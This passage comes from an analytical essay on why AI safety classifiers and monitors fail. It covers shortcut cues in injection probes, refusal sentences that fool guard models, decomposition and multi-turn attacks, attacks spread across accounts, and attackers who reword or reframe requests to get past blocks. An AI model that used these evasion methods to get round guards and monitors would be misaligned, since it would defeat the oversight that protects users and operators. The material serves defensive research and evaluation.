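The second set of probes was trained on examples that included harmless notices and conversations without injections, but no instructions to people. These probes still flagged far fewer instructions to people than the first set did. The probes in the second column were also fitted with a different method, but that method still flagged 59% of the conversations without an injection and 95% of the harmless notices when used with the usual training data, so most of the improvement is due to the data.

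Position and formatting seem to be largely separate shortcuts, so a developer who fixes one may leave the other in place. Adding conversations from the same moment but without the injection reduced false alarms on such conversations from 57% to 22%, but reduced those on harmless notices in the attack's format only from 96% to 89%. Adding harmless notices instead reduced false alarms on the notices to 12%.

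The improvement only partly carried over to applications outside the training data. False alarms stayed low, but the new probes flagged only 58% of the attacks without formatting, compared with 95% of the usual ones. The results on applications in the training data may also be somewhat inflated, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's account in each application and a probe could have learned to recognise it.

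Refusal wording is a different kind of cue because it makes harmful text look harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that in one training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful".

The study then inserted a sentence of refusal into harmful replies and left the rest of each reply unchanged. It counted how many replies changed from harmful to unharmful in the guard's judgement with at least one of three such sentences. These are the results for sentences at the start of the reply, as a share of all 282 harmful replies in one test set:

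| Guard | Detected before the change | Lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% |

WildGuard, which was trained on the set in which no refusal had a harmful label, lost more than half of its detections to the refusal sentence. It lost only 0.7% to neutral sentences, including a fact about geography, so the refusal itself must have caused the drop. The effect also depended on how fully the sentence expressed a refusal. A fragment with no refusal had no effect, a bare two-word refusal reduced detections by 4.6%, and the complete sentence reduced them by 21.4%.

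The developers of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have not disclosed their training data, so a link to the labels is harder to establish for these guards. The two larger models' losses of about 6% are also close to the losses of up to 5.7% that some other guards showed with neutral sentences. But the larger Llama Guard 3 lost as much as 23.9% with the refusal in another position and on another test set, and the smaller one lost 39.1%. Two guards from a third group were trained on data with many other kinds of safe reply, such as explanations of the danger. They lost 5.6% and 4.9%, hardly more than with neutral sentences.

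The study also removed much of the effect by switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard's components. Across seven guards, the average loss fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals nearly as well as before. This is stronger causal evidence than Fomin had for dataset shortcuts, where removing the suspect features changed almost nothing.

### What false alarms cost

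Suppose a service handles a million messages and 100 of them are malicious. On indirect injections in Fomin's comparison, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of attacks and flagged 0.4% of harmless messages. At those rates, it would catch about 37 of the service's 100 attacks, miss 63 and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Even if it caught every attack, only about one flag in 41 would be correct at the same false-positive rate. For half the flags to be correct at the present detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.004%.

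Surface cues also spread false alarms unevenly across harmless messages. Suppose a service receives about a million harmless messages and uses ProtectAI's detector, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary messages. Suppose also that 1% of the harmless messages resemble the prompts in NotInject, perhaps because the senders work in security. Those 10,000 or so messages with trigger words would cause about 4,600 false alarms, nearly a third of the total, and the other 990,000 would cause about 9,900.

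The operator can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but this also lets more attacks through. *Confidently Wrong* gives rates for harmful instructions planted in documents, first with thresholds chosen on ordinary prompts and then with thresholds reset to flag 1% of harmless documents:

| Detector | Detection rate at first | False positives at first | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
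|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 78.3% | 14.5% | 31.7% |
| ProtectAI | 35.0% | 39.7% | 1.7% |

In the imagined service, the reset would cut the larger Prompt Guard 2's false alarms from about 145,000 to 10,000, and its catches from 78 to 32. ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.444 on these documents, slightly worse than guessing, so no threshold would make it useful there. A good AUC doesn't guarantee a good threshold. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a classifier with an AUC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

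The two errors trade off because a threshold acts on scores alone. If an attack and a harmless message contain the same cue and get the same score, any threshold treats them alike. Lowering the threshold a little adds every message in a narrow band of scores to the flagged ones. The mix in that band is

malicious : harmless = (100 : 999,900) × L

where L is how many times more common such scores are among malicious messages than among harmless ones. With L = 100, which would be strong evidence in most settings, each additional catch still costs about 100 false alarms. If a cue is equally common in both kinds of message, L is 1 and each catch costs about 10,000.

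## When is malicious intent absent from the text being classified?

Better training examples corrected several of the failures described so far. For example, probes that had confused topic or format with malice learned to distinguish them once their training data included matched pairs. No amount of training would fix other errors, because the text isn't enough to determine what its sender wants.

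### The same words from two senders

Two people can send the same text, one meaning harm and the other not, and a classifier will give both the same score. So it can't treat both people correctly, whatever it has learned. If it blocks the text, it refuses the harmless person, and if it allows the text, it helps the one who means harm.

Take an invented request that 3 senders in 100 misuse. Allowing it produces 3 errors per 100 messages, and blocking it produces 97. Blocking at random with probability q produces

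3(1 − q) + 97q = 3 + 94q

errors, which is lowest when q is 0. The minimum error for this request is therefore 3%. For all traffic together, the minimum is

E = Σ P(x) · min(π(x), 1 − π(x))

where P(x) is the share of messages that consist of text x, and π(x) is the share of its senders who mean harm. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. A text that only harmless people send adds nothing to it, and neither does a text that only attackers send. The argument proves that some error remains if any text has both kinds of sender, but it doesn't say how much. It is also no excuse for a guard that flags archived office emails, since hardly any of their senders meant harm.

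The best rule can be one that makes more errors. If one missed misuse does more damage than about 32 wrongful refusals (97/3), the operator should block the request, even though 97 of every 100 people refused had a good reason to ask.

Two people seldom write a long message in exactly the same words, and the wording is some evidence of the sender's aim, but a sender can easily change it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's model o3 for the same information about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like a technical exercise and refused the blunter one. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that pairs harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, similarly found that models' behaviour on ambiguous requests often changed with small changes in wording.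 These results concern the models' own refusals, but a separate classifier that receives only the request has no more information than the models had.

### What context can add

An operator often has information that the message itself doesn't contain, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history or the sender's identity. The minimum error depends on the information the classifier receives, so adding information can reduce it.

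Suppose that account histories show a warning sign for 2 of the 3 senders who mean harm and for 10 of the 97 others. Only 2 of the 12 marked senders mean harm, so the rule with the fewest errors still allows everyone and makes 3 errors. The history is still useful if a missed misuse counts as much as 20 wrongful refusals. Allowing everyone then gives a weighted error of 3 × 20 = 60, while blocking the 12 marked senders causes 10 wrongful refusals and misses 1 misuse, for a weighted error of 10 + 20 = 30.

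Context can help much more with prompt injection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on transcripts in which an agent had read a planted instruction. The agent obeyed the instruction in the harmful transcripts and refused in the harmless ones. Monitors that judged the agent's action had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for those that judged the content of the conversation. Several of the content monitors received only the messages from the user and the tools, which are largely the same in both kinds of transcript, so they could hardly do better than guess. The 0.52 is therefore weak evidence of whether they could find a planted instruction.

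The context is less reliable when the user is the attacker. Anyone can claim a good purpose, and Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often present their requests as security research or coursework. A verified identity is harder to fake, but it doesn't establish what the person will do with the answer. So the reply is right that more information could remove the error, but it doesn't show that an operator can get that information.

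### Harm in the whole task

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Each part can pass because ordinary people ask for the same thing. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of 253 harmful agent tasks, harm can come from combining a neutral capability with particular details, even when neither would justify a refusal alone. The tasks split into six parts on average, and three guard models checked whether each part looked harmless on its own.

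Suppose a harmful task requires the answers to six questions, and ten attackers ask all six. Ten thousand ordinary users also ask each question, but only two of them ask all six. A user who asks any one of the questions has about a 0.1% chance (10/10,010) of being an attacker, while a user who asks all six has an 83% chance (10/12). A monitor that scores one message at a time can use only the first probability, however well it understands the message.

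*LLM Censorship* (2023), a theoretical paper, argues that because people can combine permitted outputs into forbidden ones, better detection models alone can't solve the problem, and developers should treat it as a computer security problem. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) then measured the effect in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They gave harmless but difficult work to a capable model with strong safeguards and left the malicious part to a weaker model with fewer. On 300 tasks that called for deliberately insecure code, Claude 3 Opus succeeded 0% of the time alone, and Llama 2 70B at most 3.3%. Together, the two models succeeded 43% of the time, without anyone defeating a safeguard. The gain was smaller with some other weak models. For example, Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 graded all the results.

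*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) used harder material, 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and that models with strong safety training refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. The questions are multiple-choice, so 1.3% is worse than guessing and reflects refusals. The fairer baseline is the attacker's own weak model, which did about as well as guessing. Several jailbreaks did better than decomposition on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often answered the questions when asked directly.

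The study then measured how well Llama Guard 3 could tell parts of refused questions from parts of questions that models normally answer. It ran the same comparison on jailbreaks made from both sets:

| Llama Guard 3 8B | AUC on jailbreaks | AUC on decomposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on the same type of attack | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training helped with both, but the decomposed questions remained harder to classify even though the defender had examples from the same attack generator.

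### Attacks over a conversation

An attacker can also reveal the aim gradually over a conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could respond to the model. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. These are some of the individual results:

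| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |

All three Amazon Nova models moved 26 to 35 points in the opposite direction. A model's result on single prompts is evidently a poor predictor of its result in a conversation.

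It is less clear that the increases come from spreading intent over several messages, because an attacker who can respond also gets more attempts and can try a different approach after each refusal. Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless questions, had the lowest average success rate of the five strategies that Conley and Chang compare, at 20.04%, while role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. They tested the models without the separate filters that a finished product might have, so the results don't measure how many of these attacks a classifier would catch.

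Classifiers that read the whole conversation can do well on the conversations their developers collect. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the security company Zscaler. The classifier condenses each turn into a short numerical summary, then compares the summaries and returns to the details when necessary. On 14,038 conversations, its F1 was 0.94, compared with about 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, the next best.

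A classifier given the whole conversation can still learn shortcuts. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that existing conversation-level detectors had an AUC of about 1.0 on synthetic test conversations. On conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. The study also did not use one dataset as a main comparison because conversation length was confounded with the labels, so a detector could have scored well by measuring length.

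Detection may also come too late. Pramod and colleagues' best monitors had an AUC of 0.95 on decomposed tasks, which suggests that a monitor with the whole transcript can usually detect the aim. The researchers then counted a flag as successful only if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completed the goal. By this measure, all 17 monitor set-ups did poorly on decomposition. A short window can't explain this result, because the window was usually longer than for injections, with a median of 10 messages compared with 2. One language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools in these transcripts, so real transcripts may be easier or harder to follow.

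### Attacks over an account, or many accounts

Monitoring an account across conversations requires choosing which messages to keep. Brown and colleagues (2025) kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single messages to 0.86 for classifying users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge has to be able to use the history. False positives still increased considerably when an attacker's harmful messages were a small share of the total.

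The parts of an attack may also come from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which attackers split an operation against thirty targets into small tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's own tests on cybersecurity exercises, a monitor that saw one session at a time caught nearly all split-up attacks when the parts were in a single session, but only about 20% when they were spread over several.

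The study's alternative is to group sessions from all accounts by the similarity of their embeddings. Once a group becomes suspicious enough, a language model examines its sessions together. This caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier, with almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the tests used only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The grouping also relies on resemblance, but between parts of the same attack.

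Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, ask what any monitor could achieve if the service can't connect an attacker's accounts. They collected 91 harmful programming tasks, which break down into 365 parts, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. They then imagined an ideal defender who knows exactly what each request provides but not who will combine the answers. If attackers get one attempt, and nothing about the accounts separates them from ordinary users, the lowest possible attack success rate is

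max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the expected number of harmless requests that the defender blocks. To stop a task, the defender has to block at least one of its parts, and blocking a part means refusing everyone who asks for it. D is the number of harmless requests lost if the defender chooses the least requested part of every task. In this dataset D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the harmless requests. An operator willing to refuse 1% of them could block about 114, which leaves attack success at about 94%.

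This is the same request that 3 in 100 senders misuse, but without the account histories. The result assumes that ordinary accounts look like the attacker's. Sun and colleagues show that a defender can stop single attempts with little downside if ordinary users ask from established accounts and attackers from new ones. They varied these groupings deliberately and don't claim to know how real users are distributed.

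### Fragment style as a proxy

A developer might respond by training a classifier on decomposed attacks. The parts of these attacks are likely to be short, narrow technical questions asked in a series. If the harmless examples are ordinary chats, this style predicts the label, and the classifier may learn it as a shortcut. The classifier would then flag many students working through problem sets and engineers debugging systems, because they write in the same way. Attackers could evade it by writing longer questions or mixing in other topics.

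No published study seems to have tested whether classifiers learn this cue, so we can only infer it from evidence on other shortcuts. Some researchers have designed their data to prevent something like it. Brown and colleagues' 2025 comparison used decomposed questions for both the safe and the unsafe class, so fragment style alone should have been of little use to Llama Guard. Llama Guard still reached an AUC of 0.76 after training, which suggests that the classes differed in some other way, perhaps in topic or difficulty. Pramod and colleagues included 583 harmless series of requests alongside 582 harmful ones. In another set, they mixed harmless steps into the harmful series so that monitors couldn't rely on harmful steps being adjacent.

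Sun and colleagues come closest to testing this. They were concerned that a template or text generator could reveal which requests belonged to an attack, so they rotated the attacker's role evenly among requests for the same part. They also tested whether a request's source could serve as a cue, and report that an attacker could remove that cue. These checks address the origin of the text more than its length or narrowness. A direct test would train a classifier on decomposed attacks and ordinary chats, then run it on students' and engineers' series of questions and on the same attacks in longer, broader messages.

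### Judging the answer instead of the sender

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, avoids part of the problem by asking what an answer would enable. It trains the chatbot itself and isn't a separate classifier. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During training, each answer receives the reward

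r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete answer to a dangerous question may have h = 1 and s = 0, which earns nothing. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The safety score depends on whether the answer would materially help someone do harm. Intent still counts when the user states it, and the policy tells the model to refuse someone who announces a plan to blow up a building.

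For the earlier request, a limited answer can be better than either allowing or blocking. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 unit to each of the 97 harmless senders and does 50 units of damage when given to each of the other 3. Allowing it yields 97 − 150 = −53, and blocking it yields 0. If a limited answer keeps 60% of the benefit and 10% of the damage, it yields 58.2 − 15 = 43.2. But if the useful details are also the dangerous ones, so that 60% of the damage remains too, the limited answer yields 58.2 − 90 = −31.8, which is worse than blocking.

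Yuan and colleagues compared two models intended to differ only in their safety training, one given refusal training and the other safe-completion training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The released models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence about the training method. In that pair, safe-completion training also improved safety on ambiguous prompts. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks,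 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Withholding the details disadvantages people who have a good reason to want them. When GPT-5 received the technical question about fireworks, it declined to give the figures and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A licensed professional would get the same answer as an attacker, since the model can't tell them apart either. *OpenSafeIntent* reports that an overview of the original topic isn't always safe, and that models were safer when they turned an ambiguous request into a different, safer task.

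Safe completion doesn't solve decomposition, because the reward depends on a single prompt and the final response to it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the capable model's answers were harmless in themselves, so even perfect judgment of each answer would have allowed it.

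## Why do attackers find and use the gap?

An attacker sends a message for a purpose and can usually reword it with little effort, so when a classifier blocks it, the attacker has good reason to keep the purpose and change the rest. Researchers have modelled this choice as a game since at least 2004, which describes adversarial Goodhart precisely in terms of gains and losses.

### The attacker's calculation

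Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The filter's developer commits to a rule, and the spammer looks for the cheapest change that gets a message past it. The spammer makes the change only if it costs less than there is to gain. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, express the same choice in one formula. With the notation slightly changed, an attacker who starts with message x sends

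Δ(x) = argmax_y [ g · f(y) − c(x, y) ]

Here y is any message the attacker could send, including x itself. f(y) is 1 if the classifier lets y through and 0 if it blocks it, g is the value to the attacker of getting through, and c(x, y) is the cost of turning x into y. "Argmax" picks the y that maximizes the bracketed expression. The cost includes lost usefulness as well as effort. For example, a spammer can delete a malware link in a second, but the message is then much less useful to them.

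Take an invented classifier with

score = 3w + h

where w is 1 if a message has attack-like wording, h is 1 if it has a harmful function, and both are otherwise 0. The classifier blocks any score above 2.5. Getting an attack through is worth 10. Rewording it costs 1, and removing its harmful function costs 10, because the attacker gives up everything the message was for.

| What the attacker changes | Score | Result | Gain minus cost |
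|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | Blocked | 0 |
| Wording | 1 | Passes | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Function | 3 | Blocked | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Both | 0 | Passes | 10 − 11 = −1 |

The attacker rewords the message, which passes with a score of 1 and is as harmful as before.

### What a more robust rule gives up

Suppose the developer swaps the weights, so that the score is w + 3h. The reworded attack now scores 3, and the classifier blocks it. To get through, the attacker would have to remove the harmful function, and would then gain nothing by getting through.

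The developer may have had a good reason not to start with this rule. Suppose the classifier detects attack-like wording in 95 of 100 old attacks but harmful function in only 80, because function is harder to identify from text. Suppose it also wrongly detects each feature in 1 of 100 harmless messages.

| Rule | Old attacks caught | Caught after all attackers reword |
|---|---|---|
| 3w + h | 95 | 0 |
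| w + 3h | 80 | 80 |

A developer who compares the rules on a set of known attacks will choose the first. Blocking whenever either feature appears would catch at least 95 of the old attacks, but it could double the false alarms. Once every attacker had reworded their attacks, the wording feature would produce only false alarms.

Hardt and colleagues prove a more general result for settings where every message has a level, and moving to a higher level takes effort equal to the difference, while any other move takes none. The defender then loses nothing by ignoring all other information and accepting every message above some level. If a rule accepts even one message at a given level, anyone at that level or above can switch to it without effort.

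The best cut-off in their model is stricter than it would be if nobody gamed the test, to allow for the money or effort people will spend to pass. This makes sense for their opening example, a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, because parents of good pupils can buy books too. A stricter cut-off suits a chatbot less well, since it would also block harmless users who don't disguise their messages.

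Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They assumed that links and phone numbers were hard for a spammer to give up and that the number of words was easy to change. Their classifier beat a standard one after even a small amount of gaming, even when their estimates of this difficulty were somewhat wrong. Blending the two classifiers often gave a good balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. But the gaming was simulated, and they call their figures for this difficulty "rather arbitrary", so the test gives little evidence of how real spammers would have reacted.

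Better evidence comes from people who were free to respond as they liked. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app paid them if an algorithm classified them from their phone use as, for example, high earners. The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to change. Participants manipulated text messages more than calls, which cost more, and outgoing communication more easily than incoming. The researchers then built rules that accounted for these differences, although this made the rules fit the original data less closely. When they disclosed how the rules worked, standard rules lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while the adjusted rules lost about 8%.

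A developer of safety classifiers would need similar measurements for attackers, who are unlikely to take part in a study. Even when the developer knows the attackers' costs, finding the best rule can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates Hardt and colleagues' result that the problem is computationally intractable for general cost functions.

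### What happened with spam

Early spam filters often used naive Bayes, the word-counting method described above. According to Dalvi and colleagues, these filters did well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When developers adjusted the filters, spammers found new tricks.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated one round of this contest on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. A filter designed with the spammer in mind missed only 93. For each incoming message x′, it estimated how likely a spammer was to send it by calculating

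P_A(x′) = Σ P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the spammer starts with spam message x, and the sum covers every x that the spammer would send as x′.

The new filter also raised no false alarms, while the ordinary filter raised two. Since the simulated spammer disguised almost everything, a message that openly looked like spam was probably legitimate. This inference would let spam through if some spammers didn't disguise their messages. The filter also required information about the spammer's costs, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed.

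When Dalvi and colleagues ran the contest between spammer and filter for more rounds, it never settled. The spammer added certain innocent words until the filter began to treat them as signs of spam, then dropped them. Once the filter treated those words as signs of legitimate mail again, the spammer went back to using them.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users, one with naive Bayes and one with maximum entropy, which learns its word weights by fitting the labels directly. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The numbers of test messages are in brackets:

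| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary text but not in spam | 112 (none) | 149 (none) |
| First words that work in tests | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found in tests | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The first row shows the most effective of several collections of ordinary text for each filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) is more sceptical, pointing out that, without feedback, adding random or common words didn't work against naive Bayes. This is consistent with Lowd and Meek's results, in which random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, and merely common words worked only when hundreds were added. But a spammer could do much better by comparing ordinary text with published spam, without sending any test messages.

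Before the attacks, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter. But it was easier to beat with test messages because it gave some words much larger weights. When it was trained to use smaller weights, the spammer needed 60–100% more words. Lowd and Meek expected that reducing the weights further would make the filter less accurate when nobody was attacking it.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. In a separate test, the attacks reduced the amount of spam that a naive Bayes filter blocked by 63–87%, and the amount that a maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. However, the spam in the final test used the same word lists as the retraining data. Lowd and Meek assume, and hope, that developers can retrain a filter faster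 than spammers can find new words.

### Learning from blocks and trying again

Attackers seldom know a safety classifier's exact rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that most work in its field assumes people know the rule, and instead studies people who respond to an estimate of it. An estimate may be enough to evade a classifier. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek give efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier to evade it. Each block or pass helps the attacker by showing which side of the threshold a message falls on.

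Gathering this information takes effort, but attackers can reuse what they learn. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for an attacker who wants to get 10 million past a filter, whereas even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Attackers can also share what works, so thousands of people may benefit from one person's search. They also choose when to act, while the operator has to keep the classifier working all the time.

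An attacker who wants a single forbidden answer also needs only one success. If each try has a 1% chance and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The tries probably aren't independent, though, and this can make the true figure lower or higher. If an attacker sends 500 versions of the same idea, the classifier may block them all for the same reason. If the idea has a 1% chance of working and all the versions succeed or fail together, the chance of success after 500 tries is still 1%. But an attacker who learns from each block can do better. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure, the attacker has about a 90% chance of succeeding within 20 tries, compared with 18% for 20 independent tries at 1% each.

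The operator can also limit the number of tries. If it suspends an account after ten blocks, an attacker with one account and independent tries has only about a 10% chance of success, and needs 50 accounts to make 500 tries. Needing only one success also helps the attacker less in a long operation, which may require many answers and gives the operator a chance to notice the attack each time.

### How many attackers adapt?

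In all these models, the attacker is capable and persistent. Many real attackers may have little skill, copy a jailbreak from a public forum and give up when it fails. Resemblance to known attacks is a useful measure against them. The formula also covers this case, since someone who gains less than 1 from getting through won't reword a message when the effort of rewording is 1.

In the invented example, the better rule depends on how many attackers adapt. The rule based on wording catches 95 in 100 attacks that haven't been reworded and none that have, while the rule based on function catches 80 in 100 either way. The rule based on wording is therefore better when fewer than about 16% of attackers reword their messages, even though anyone can evade it with little effort.

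Reports of real misuse include both kinds of attacker. Computer Weekly's account of a January 2025 Google report mentions a "handful" of low-effort cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Gemini models. One group pasted in public prompts and added basic coding instructions. Gemini supplied one harmless-looking piece of code but refused to write it in another programming language.

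Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes attackers who changed their approach after a refusal. An actor linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and got a safety response. The actor then presented the request as part of a hacking competition and got useful help. Google says the actor "appeared to learn from this interaction", because the same pretext turned up in later requests. An Iranian state-sponsored group that ran into safety responses posed as a student or a researcher writing a paper. As the model predicts, these attackers changed the part of the request that was easy to change and kept its function. Google disabled the actors' assets and strengthened its classifiers and Gemini.

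Such pretexts now seem fairly common among the groups Google follows. Google later reported that threat actors often pose as cybersecurity experts when they prompt Gemini. Less skilled attackers may also be able to buy pretexts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a maturing underground market in AI tools for phishing and malware, although the advertised features it lists don't include getting past safety classifiers.

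This evidence doesn't show whether the share of attackers who adapt is above or below a figure such as 16%. Google describes individual cases and doesn't say how many blocked users tried again or how many then succeeded. The cases are also a skewed sample. Google's analysts concentrate on state-backed groups and organised criminals, who are probably more persistent than the average person trying a jailbreak. But the analysts can describe only the attackers they noticed, and those who adapted best are the easiest to miss.

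An operator could get a better estimate from its own logs by taking a random sample of blocked accounts, having reviewers read what each user sent next, and counting how many asked for the same thing in different words. It would also need to look for the same requests from new accounts, since a user who returns under another name would otherwise be counted as having given up.

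## How have classifiers fared against attackers who adapt?

Operators rarely know how many of their attackers adapt, but researchers can measure how a classifier performs against attacks that adapt by playing the attacker themselves. A static evaluation uses a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence, whereas in an adaptive evaluation the tester changes the attacks in response to it.

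The two kinds of test usually count success differently. Suppose the tester has n goals, such as getting an assistant to send a certain file to an outsider. The static attack success rate is

(1/n) Σ s(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the one fixed attack for goal i, and s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. The adaptive rate is typically

(1/n) Σ maxₖ s(aᵢₖ)

where aᵢₖ is the kth attempt at goal i. The max means that a single success is enough, however many attempts fail. An adaptive rate is therefore higher partly because the attempts improve and partly because there are more of them.

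Static tests are still common. The attacks in *PIDS-Bench* come from six fixed types, and the attacker gets no feedback from the detector.

### Rewording without feedback

The least adaptive attacker rewords a request once, without seeing how the target reacts. Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested this in *Intent Laundering*, using three collections of openly harmful requests. One of them, AdvBench, is highly repetitive. By their measure of similarity, only about 11% of its requests had no close match in the collection, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. They removed near-duplicates and kept 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests, along with 200 from HarmBench and 288 from StrongREJECT.

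OpenAI's GPT-5.1 replaced alarming words with neutral ones and moved each request into a fictional setting, with instructions to keep its aim. Golchin and Wetter sent the original and reworded requests to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and a version of Claude Sonnet. GPT-5.1 also judged the replies. An original request succeeded if the reply was unsafe, while a reworded one succeeded only if the reply was also practical enough to use in the real world. The table gives the average success rate across the ten models:

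| Collection | Original requests | Reworded once | After further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% |

Success rose sharply for every model. After one rewording, the lowest rate for any model on any collection was 70.5%.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models had refused the original requests largely because of the alarming words. But the rewording both replaced those words with neutral ones and added a fictional setting, which is itself a familiar jailbreak technique. To separate the effects, they would have needed one version with neutral words in a real setting and another with alarming words in a fictional one.

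Another weakness is that GPT-5.1 both wrote the requests and judged the replies. On a sample of 100 replies, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, more often than the experts agreed with each other. However, Golchin and Wetter note that most replies fell into one class, so a judge that always gave the more common answer would also have done well.

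Mistakes by the judge matter most in the last column, because the rewriter kept retrying the requests the judge had marked as failures. If the judge wrongly marked one failed attempt in ten as a success, the four further rounds on HarmBench would turn 34% of the remaining failures into apparent successes, or about 7 of the 12.5 points gained. The same error rate couldn't explain a rise from 4% to 88% after a single rewording.

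Both authors work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models, so their employer has a commercial interest in the conclusion that widely used free datasets are inadequate. That makes an independent replication more valuable, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the results.

The study tested the models' own refusals, so its success rates don't measure how many reworded requests a separate classifier would catch. A small guard might do worse than the models, and a guard that checks replies might do better, since the judge found usable harmful detail in nearly all of the unsafe replies. The finding about the test collections still applies to guards, because researchers use AdvBench and HarmBench to test them as well as models. A high detection rate on such openly harmful requests is little evidence that a guard will catch disguised ones. Young's test of guards on disguised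 requests suggests the same, though less clearly.

### Learning only whether an attack worked

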